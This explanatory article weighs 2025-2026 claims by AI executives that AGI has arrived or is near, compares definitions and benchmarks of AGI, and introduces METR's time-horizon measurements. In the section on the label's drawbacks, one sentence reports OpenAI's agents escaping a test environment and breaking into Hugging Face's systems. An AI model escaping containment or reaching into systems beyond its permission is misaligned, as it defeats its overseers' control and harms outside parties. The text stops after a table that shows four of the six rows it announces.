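# Is artificial general intelligence imminent? The claims, the evidence, and what simple failures prove

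## What have AI developers claimed about AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across most or all intellectual tasks, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. The term first named a research ambition. In 2010 DeepMind became the first company to make AGI a business goal, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026), and OpenAI followed five years later. In 2025 and 2026, executives at AI developers and at the firms that sell them chips began to say that AGI was near, and then that it had arrived. Critics point to simple tasks that these systems get wrong. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that he was sure people would find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do and OpenAI's newest model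 cannot.

The executives have claimed either that AGI already exists (an arrival claim) or that it will exist within a few years (an imminence claim). Anyone with access to the system in question can, at least in principle, test an arrival claim now. An imminence claim cannot be settled until those years have passed, and a mistake by today's model does not contradict it.

### The systems behind the claims

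Every system in this dispute has a large language model at its core. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that developers train to predict the next token of text. A token, the unit the model reads and writes, is often a short word, a fragment of a longer one, or a group of digits. Developers also bill by the token. For GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

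Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In symbols, the probability that the model gives to a whole text of n tokens is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

and the first stage of training adjusts the values inside the network so that real text scores highly on this measure. Further training then rewards the model for useful answers and finished tasks.

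A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps are tokens too, and the model reads them as it produces later tokens, so it can use a half-finished calculation the way a person uses notes on scrap paper. OpenAI's o1, from September 2024, was an early example.

In tool use, the model writes a request in an agreed format, and outside software such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a chess engine carries it out and returns the result to the model as text. When the tools are a screen, a mouse and a keyboard, developers call this computer use. A model that works through a long task this way, repeatedly acting and reading the results, is called an agent.

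In a test, the software that runs that loop is called the harness. It controls what information the model receives and keeps, and which actions it may take. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A model's score depends on the harness as well as the benchmark. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Live Science reports that Astra scored 99.9% in one harness and 62.7% in the benchmark's own standard harness. The model was the same both times, so a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

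### The claims in order

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a January 2025 blog post called "Reflections" that the company was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Strictly, this is a claim about know-how and gives no date. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, nonetheless took Altman to be saying that AGI was imminent, and noted that by August he was calling the term unhelpful. According to Kahn, Altman had already told Bloomberg around the time of the post that AGI "has become a very sloppy term".

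Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". In its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic said it expected such systems by late 2026 or 2027, based on current research trends, and described them as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. This amounts to a claim that AGI is imminent, and it is more specific than Altman's.

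Late in 2025 Altman suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that AGI might already have "whooshed by", as a Windows Central headline put it. On 23 March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, when AI would pass a test for AGI that involved starting a technology company and growing it until it was worth $1 billion. Fridman wondered whether that might take another five to twenty years. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang said. He then pointed out that the company would not have to stay valuable, since Fridman "didn't say forever". Later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent, which The Verge, in a report reposted by SoylentNews, treated as a slight retreat. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) credits the billion-dollar definition to Huang,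 but Fridman proposed it and Huang accepted it.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still claimed that spring that AGI was near. "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there," he said in an interview reported by R&D World, and he thought it "extremely clear" that AGI would come "within the next couple years". He did not explain what he was measuring with those percentages. He expected a system that was still "jagged", superhuman at some tasks and poor at some basic ones, but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer.

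The investor Marc Andreessen, who funds AI companies but does not run a laboratory, went further on Joe Rogan's podcast. TechRadar's *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* reports that he named GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 as the models that had become "as smart as a person".

By the summer some executives had begun to speak of the singularity, usually meaning the point at which AI passes human intelligence and improves faster than people can predict or control. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity (Știrile ProTV, *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*). In July Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Mint, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*). Yet in another podcast appearance that month, he described AGI as very near and the then-current GPT-5.6 as close to the threshold (summarised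 in Chinese by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*). Altman's two claims are hard to reconcile, because on the usual meanings AGI should come before the singularity. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complained that none of the executives had said what they meant (*Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*).

Claims about AGI were most frequent in the first week of September, around the launch of Astra. Altman spoke first, in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, a Sources podcast interview that its *Trailer* announced for 1 September. Information Age quotes him calling AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", and saying that declaring AGI would have no significance. In the same interview he conceded that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". According to Axios (2026), he said at a preview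 for important customers that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent things that matter, which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

Two days after the podcast, on 3 September, Brockman told reporters at a briefing on the launch, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, 2026). He was more tentative in other remarks, saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI (Fortune, 2026). He left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, reproduced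 in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). OpenAI's launch posts reported only benchmark results and did not use the word "AGI".

The next day, Stratechery published *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. Brockman says "we're into the AGI era now", but doesn't settle on which model marks the change: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". Somewhere in there, he adds, "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". Saying the era has begun sounds like a claim that AGI has arrived, but "going to cross" is a claim that it is imminent.

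Huang wrote on X on Sunday 6 September, without hedging, that "AGI has arrived," and credited Astra. Brockman reshared the post but kept his reservation that people might see AGI in "this model, the last one, or the next one" (Business Today). On the same day, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives considered the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected an internal AGI system before the end of 2026. According to reports from the first six days of September, then, OpenAI's president thought AGI was here, its chief executive thought the word meant little, and executives at the company thought they had not yet reached it.

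Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote on X on 22 November that "superintelligence has arrived", and added "Welcome to the singularity". Superintelligence usually means an AI well beyond human ability, so his claim implies that AGI already exists. Musk was replying to a joke about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had said that he and Claude had proved it. El Cronista notes that Musk's post named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

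On 1 December, Altman told an Amazon Web Services conference that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'*). He did not mention AGI in that statement.

### What the speakers left out

To check a claim about AGI, readers need to know which system the speaker means, how the speaker defines AGI, when it arrived or will arrive, and what evidence supports the claim. If the speaker doesn't name a system, there is nothing to test, and if the speaker doesn't define AGI, no result can count for or against the claim. A forecast without a date can never be proven wrong, and readers have to take a claim without evidence on trust. The table shows which of these details each speaker gave.

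| Speaker and date | Kind of claim | System | Definition | Date of AGI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January 2025 | Know-how, widely heard as imminence | None | "As we have traditionally understood it" | None | None |
| Amodei's Anthropic, March 2025 | Imminence | None yet | Nobel-winner level in most disciplines | Late 2026 or 2027 | Research trends |
| Huang, 23 March 2026 | Arrival | No single model | Fridman's: build a $1 billion company | Now | None |
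| Brockman, spring 2026 | Imminence | None yet | Almost any intellectual task on a computer | "Next couple years" | Anecdotes from users |
| Andreessen, 2026 | Arrival | GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.0 | "As smart as a person" | About three months earlier | His own use of the models |
| Brockman, 3–4 September 2026 | Arrival, hedged | Astra, or the model before or after it | None firm | About now | Computer use, benchmark scores |
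| Huang, 6 September 2026 | Arrival | Astra | None | Now | Size of the training run |
| Musk, 22 November 2026 | Arrival, of superintelligence | None | None | Now | None |

A claim with a full row can be checked, but it may still be wrong. Andreessen fills every cell, but his evidence is only his own impression that "99% of the time" an AI's answer to his questions beats what he would get from almost any expert he can reach. Critics can still test his claim because they know which models to use and what to compare them with.

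In his September post, by contrast, Huang says which system reached AGI and when, but the detail he offers in support is a count of chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) gives the figure as more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and Roytburg adds that an earlier version of the post, which Huang deleted, said 300,000. Either number measures what went into Astra, not what it can do. Marcus told Business Today that Huang had supplied "no evidence and no definitions", and he is plainly right at least about the definitions.

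Brockman's claim is harder to assess. If the first AGI may turn out to be the next model, no test of Astra can show him to be wrong, which is a serious defect in a claim that AGI has arrived. But he gave Stratechery a reason for the vagueness. He said OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". This has some merit, because adults exist even though nobody can name the day on which a child becomes one in every sense. But a vague word still needs some account of a clear case, and Brockman gave only a partial one: a system that can learn, adapt to its user's needs and operate a computer. OpenAI's charter has a fuller definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but he did not argue that Astra meets it.

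### What the label is worth

Nvidia clearly stands to gain. Huang's post promised "400K GPUs coming online next", and The Next Web points out that those chips are revenue Nvidia has yet to book. Nvidia had also put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Lochmiller's company, Crusoe, built the data centre there where OpenAI trained Astra, and it was raising about $3 billion from investors when he made the remark. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI was a marketing term, and added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

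It is less clear whether the word "AGI" itself moves prices. Roytburg reports that on the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2%, while shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. One analyst told her that investors were rewarding the companies most exposed to OpenAI because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead. That explanation requires Astra to be a strong model, but not to be AGI.

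The label also has drawbacks, mostly for the developer. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Altman told Axios that progress on safety would set the pace of releases from then on. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. A company that announced AGI that week would face questions about why it was selling it. Huang faced much less of that pressure because he supplies the hardware and isn't responsible for any model.

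Under an earlier contract, declaring AGI could also have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable technology. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, under terms that covered OpenAI's models up to AGI but excluded AGI itself. Press reports at the time said that OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had been reached. Kahn, citing The Information, writes that the 2023 agreement for a further $10 billion defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the two companies announced new terms requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

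That trigger now appears to be gone. Brockman said at the Astra briefing that the term was no longer tied to one, and Stratechery's interviewer also said he thought AGI was out of the Microsoft agreement. If they are right, Brockman's "we're there" did not shift any rights or money between the two companies. The change removes one motive for declaring AGI early, but it also removes a reason to be careful with the word, because a declaration no longer risks a legal dispute with a company that has billions of dollars at stake.

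Roytburg records Marcus's question about Huang: did he not have a financial incentive to declare AGI? He did. The Next Web, after listing Nvidia's interests at length, says correctly that none of them makes the claim false. An interest changes how much one can learn from the fact that someone has spoken. In probability terms, hearing a claim should multiply the odds that it is true by the ratio

P(speaker says it, if true) ÷ P(speaker says it, if false)

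Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip seller would announce AGI with probability 0.9 if it had arrived and 0.6 if it had not. The ratio is 1.5, so a listener who thought there was a 10% chance that AGI had arrived should raise that to about 14%. The announcement is therefore weak evidence for AGI. Who owns the shares doesn't affect what the tests of Astra show. Huang's record pushes the ratio closer to 1, since by Fortune's count he had already declared AGI twice before September.

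Remarks that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight, such as Huang's zero percent or Brockman's admission that OpenAI's models still struggle with some very basic tasks. Altman's "marketing term" remark seems to be another, though it is also convenient for a company that might fail to convince people it has AGI. Insiders do have the advantage of early access, as Brockman had used Astra before almost anyone outside OpenAI could. Critics also have interests at stake. Marcus, who built an AI company and sold it to Uber, has argued for about 25 years that systems of this kind have deep flaws. It would be hard for him to concede that a language model had become AGI, so his objections deserve the same discount as Huang's announcements.

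## What would a system have to do to count as AGI?

Researchers have been proposing tests of machine intelligence since 1950 but have never agreed on one for AGI. The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, checked Huang's and Brockman's claims about Astra in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It therefore compared the model with a long list of proposals, which differ over how many kinds of task a system must handle, how well it must do them and how much help it may have. Astra passes some easily and falls well short of others.

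### Goals, environments and levels

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a maze, a board game or a simulated office. An agent π gets the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

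where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

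Because of that weighting, failures in simple games lower an agent's score more than failures in complicated ones, which gives some support to critics who test models on tic-tac-toe. But the formula only ranks agents and sets no score at which one counts as AGI. Nobody can compute the scores exactly either, because no procedure finds the shortest program for every environment.

ARC-AGI-3 is probably the closest practical test to Legg and Hutter's measure. It gives an agent no instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, lists the abilities it tests as exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. ARC Prize declines to treat Astra's near-perfect score in one harness as proof of AGI. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* explains that the benchmark's environments are bounded and deterministic,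 with closed goals. Legg and Hutter's sum covers a far wider range of environments.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by a Google DeepMind team that included Legg, replaces the single score with a grid. One axis is generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, and the other is performance, measured against people. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or a little better, a "competent" one at least matches the median skilled adult, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. There are two more grades between "competent" and "superhuman", and a separate scale for autonomy. In 2023 the team rated ChatGPT "emerging AGI" and left the "competent AGI" cell empty.

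A competent AGI has to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, so it can still do badly on some. One embarrassing mistake is therefore not enough to show that a system fails. A critic would have to test it on a wide sample of cognitive tasks and find it below the median on about half of them. For Astra, the evidence is too patchy to settle the matter, since the AGI Society found no direct evaluation of the model on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

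Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks generality is enough for a system to count as AGI. As Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the first large language models were barely articulate, but they were general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman only at a narrow task. On that basis, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader capacity, because predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar.

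A system fails this test only if, like a chess engine, it can't do anything beyond the job its designers gave it. On that view, AGI arrived years before Astra and three years before Huang announced it. Wrong answers are not evidence against this, because the test doesn't count low skill against a system. The position is consistent, but most people who ask whether AGI is here are asking how skilled it is. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet. But that requirement concerns how a system learns, and a machine that learned inefficiently might still do everything a person can.

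### Definitions about work

OpenAI's charter requires much more. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the charter's definition into two requirements. The system must handle many kinds of paid work, and it must be autonomous enough that nobody has to direct every action. The word "outperform" adds a third requirement, because the system must do most paid work better than people, not just equally well.

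The charter's wording leaves open whether to count by share of occupations, tasks or wages, and each could give a different answer. The answer could also depend on whether the count includes physical work, which a model without a body cannot do.

OpenAI's figures for Astra suggest progress but don't show that it meets the charter's standard. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows with several steps. None of these results includes a comparison with office workers doing the same tasks, so they can't show that Astra outperforms them. The 41.4% score on whole workflows is also hard to reconcile with the charter's phrase "highly autonomous".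 Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions "expose serious flaws" in the claims about Astra, and she seems to be right about the charter's definition.

Anthropic's definition of "powerful AI" is stricter still. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the full description, in which the system exceeds the most capable humans in the world, works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A system would fall short if even one specialist still did better in a listed field. Anthropic's forecast for late 2026 or 2027 is therefore bolder than a forecast of AGI under most other definitions, and it could be wrong even if AGI by the charter's standard already existed.

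Forrester, a research and advisory firm, has a far more lenient standard. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building its own tools, and it divided AGI's arrival into four stages. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* places Astra at stage one. The model wrote its own Python libraries partway through ARC-AGI-3 games, which Forrester accepted as tool-building. It learned within a session but didn't retain what it had learned afterward. It could ask questions to clarify a goal, but not reliably.

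Forrester deserves some credit for publishing its criteria a year before the model appeared. But its stage one covers a system that works within a specific domain under close supervision, which drops both the generality and the autonomy in the firm's main definition. Even by Forrester's own count, Astra is "just barely over the thresholds" on only two of the three criteria.

### Ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", a standard that makes no reference to the economy. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus.

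Hendrycks and colleagues built their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists derived the theory through factor analysis. They gave many people many different tests, looked for results that rose and fell together, and inferred a smaller number of underlying abilities. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory beneath it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the six physical or sensory ones before defining their ten domains.

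Each domain is worth 10 of the 100 points, split among its parts. General knowledge, for example, gives two points each to common sense, science, social science, history and culture. Many of the questions are very easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

| Domain (10 points each) | What it tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts and commonsense | 8 | 9 |
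| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what it has newly learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
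| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Simple tasks done quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Only a total of 100% counts as AGI, so a lasting shortfall in any domain is enough to fail. Anyone may run the tests by hand with whatever materials they think best, but in August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Astra has no official score. If Astra's learning vanishes at the end of a session, as Forrester reports, Astra would lose most or all of the ten points for long-term memory storage and could not be AGI on this definition, however well it did in other domains.

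Critics have mostly objected to how the score is calculated. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage still gets nine points for speed, and he doubts that a system that can't retain new information should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is a plain average of the ten domain scores, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 zero. These objections are a good reason not to read 57% as "57% of the way to AGI", but they don't change the verdict, because a system with no long-term memory storage can score at most 90% and fails under either method.

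*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a different problem, which is that Hendrycks and colleagues leave autonomous action out of their definition and don't state whether performing when prompted is enough. A model could in principle score 100% but fail to meet the definition in OpenAI's charter because it acts only when instructed. The paper also credits the framework for using a structure that psychologists had already fixed, which prevents a developer from passing by picking the domains in which its model excels.

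### Ten tasks and a bet

Marcus also has a second standard, and it is the one he cited against Huang. On 30 December 2024 Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, expected fast progress and gave odds of ten to one. If AI systems can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if they can't, Brundage gives $20,000. The tasks are:

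1. Watch a new mainstream film, follow the plot, know when to laugh, and summarise it without inventing anything.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging obituaries and short biographies to the standard of the *New York Times*, without obvious fabrications.
4. Pick up almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it.
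5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases.
6. Reliably produce bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines for a user who isn't an expert.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same condition.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that software can verify.

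Under the bet, a panel of judges decides whether each task is technically feasible with around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Some tailoring to each task is fine, but ten entirely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

They describe four of the tasks as things one might expect of ordinary adults, two as needing expert ability, and four as pushing "to the limits of the most proficient humans". A system has to do eight of the ten, so it must do at least two of the four hardest. An ordinary adult would manage about four tasks, a good lawyer perhaps five, and hardly anyone who has ever lived could do eight. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The list's origin supports the complaint, because Marcus took it from two earlier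 essays whose criteria covered both AGI and intelligence on a par with leading humans.

Marcus and Brundage offered eight successes in their bet as strong evidence of AGI, but they never wrote that fewer would rule it out. Brundage would lose the bet if a system did only the first six tasks, yet that system would still match most people at every task on the list that most people can do. The list is therefore a reasonable way to confirm AGI but a poor way to deny it, though Marcus has used it for both.

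Around the launch, in remarks that a forum user quoted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. By 6 September he estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI. Marcus is a sceptic, and the bet's judges have not ruled. The best published evidence for Astra probably concerns the video-game task, because ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games and Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. But those games are small puzzle worlds, and playing them well is still far from playing "almost any" commercial game.

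Later results in mathematics bear on tasks 9 and 10. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as relayed by the AGI Society, a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it. Task 10 requires this kind of formalisation, but after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task, Marcus and Brundage set its test at 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and required success on all 20. One proof that OpenAI chose is encouraging but falls far short of that test. Even so, task 10 now looks like the most reachable of the four hardest tasks.

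Task 9 is harder to judge. A different model found the proof, so Astra gets no credit for it, but the bet is about AI systems in general and its judges could consider the result. They would have to decide whether settling an old conjecture shifts a paradigm, and how much humans contributed. The human contribution also matters for the November claim about the Riemann hypothesis, where an Anthropic researcher shared the credit with Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "helping" to solve long-open problems, which leaves the same doubt about how much humans did. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with checkable answers, doesn't bear directly on any of the ten tasks.

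### The dispute in *Nature*

In a 2026 *Nature* essay, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that it does. Part of their evidence is the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from a person. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal, and in the long version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and his colleagues of redefining the term "AGI".

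According to the reply, AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including new ones, and it cites Legg and Hutter for the standard formal statement. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train towards them, so a high score is weak evidence of such competence. The Turing test is also easy to game. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed a version of it by using conversational tricks on non-expert judges.

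They also argue that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to separate photographs with people in them from those without, then sorted pictures they had never seen, but nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly. In a more recent study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models often reached the same verdicts using different criteria, and they gave confident answers when evidence was limited and people tended to withhold judgment.

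The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Legg and Hutter's formula counts only rewards, so an agent that collected high rewards in every environment by "statistical approximation" would be as intelligent as their scale allows. Anyone who adopts their standard cannot also argue from a system's inner processes. The older meaning of AGI was also less settled than the reply suggests, since Musser writes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago.

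The complaint about robustness is much stronger. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call current systems brittle and sensitive to how a prompt is framed, and researchers can check this claim about behaviour model by model. Overconfidence when evidence is thin is also a behaviour, and it would lower a system's score on any test that includes such cases. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the tests that models pass cover enough of the world to stand in for a wide range of environments, which a conversation with a judge plainly doesn't.

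### How Astra fares

The AGI Society's comparison shows how little direct evidence there is. Its entry for Astra on Turing's imitation game is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning that the results come from earlier models. It gives the same entry for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by originating something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society concluded the published evidence does not yet establish that Astra has reached AGI, a conclusion that reflects missing tests as much as missing abilities.

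The table applies each definition to Astra. The last column shows whether the definition requires reliability, because a simple failure can refute a claim of AGI only under a definition that requires it.

| Definition | What would fail it | Astra | Requires reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: generality alone | Being confined to the job it was built for | Passes | No |
| Turing test, part of Chen and colleagues' case | Judges can tell it from a person | Evidence only from earlier GPT models | No |
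| *Levels of AGI*, "emerging" | Falling below an unskilled person on most cognitive tasks | Passes, as ChatGPT did in 2023 | No |
| Forrester, stage one | No learning, collaboration or tool-building, even under supervision | Passes, barely, by Forrester's scoring | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Nothing: it has no pass mark | No score possible | No, though failures lower the score |
| *Levels of AGI*, "competent" | Falling below the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | Unsettled | Only across most tasks |
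| OpenAI's charter | People do most paid work better, or must direct it | Not shown, and probably fails | Yes, wherever the work does |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A lasting shortfall in any of ten domains | No score, and probably fails on memory | Yes |
| Marcus and Brundage | Missing three or more of ten tasks | One or two tasks at most, by Marcus's estimate | Yes, in six of the ten |
| Anthropic's "powerful AI" | Falling short of the best humans | Not shown | Yes, by implication |

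The definitions that require reliability differ in which mistakes would disqualify a system. Hendrycks and colleagues test arithmetic directly, and their working-memory domain includes updating a short list of digits through a series of operations. A system that persistently failed either test could not reach 100%. The digit test is a small case of state tracking, keeping a correct record of a changing situation, which a chess player also has to do after every move. Under the charter, the same mistakes would matter only to the extent that they harmed paid work, so miscounting would disqualify an automated bookkeeper but losing at tic-tac-toe would not. Marcus and Brundage require reliability or forbid making things up in tasks 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, and their 20-out-of-20 rule requires reliability in task 10. A system that kept making things up and getting details wrong would fail all six, so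 it could score at most four even if it won a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel.

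## What is the evidence that AGI is near?

The main argument that AGI is near is an extrapolation, and it has four steps:

1. The measured ability of AI systems has grown steadily for several years.
2. That growth will continue for some years more.
3. The measurements track general ability, and not only skill at the kinds of task in the tests.
4. Therefore AGI is near.

Anthropic made a similar argument when it cited research trends to support its forecast for late 2026 or 2027. The record of past growth is very good, but the tests cover some kinds of intellectual work far better than others.

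### Measuring ability in hours

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, produces the most widely cited measurements. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Skilled people first do a set of tasks, mostly in programming and related technical work, and METR records how long they take. Some tasks take a person a few seconds and others take many hours. Each model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

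P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

A 16-hour horizon means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. People often misread it as the time the model spends working, which may well be only minutes.

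The first four values in the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), and the last two from later updates. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the middle rows are probably a little high.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
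| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
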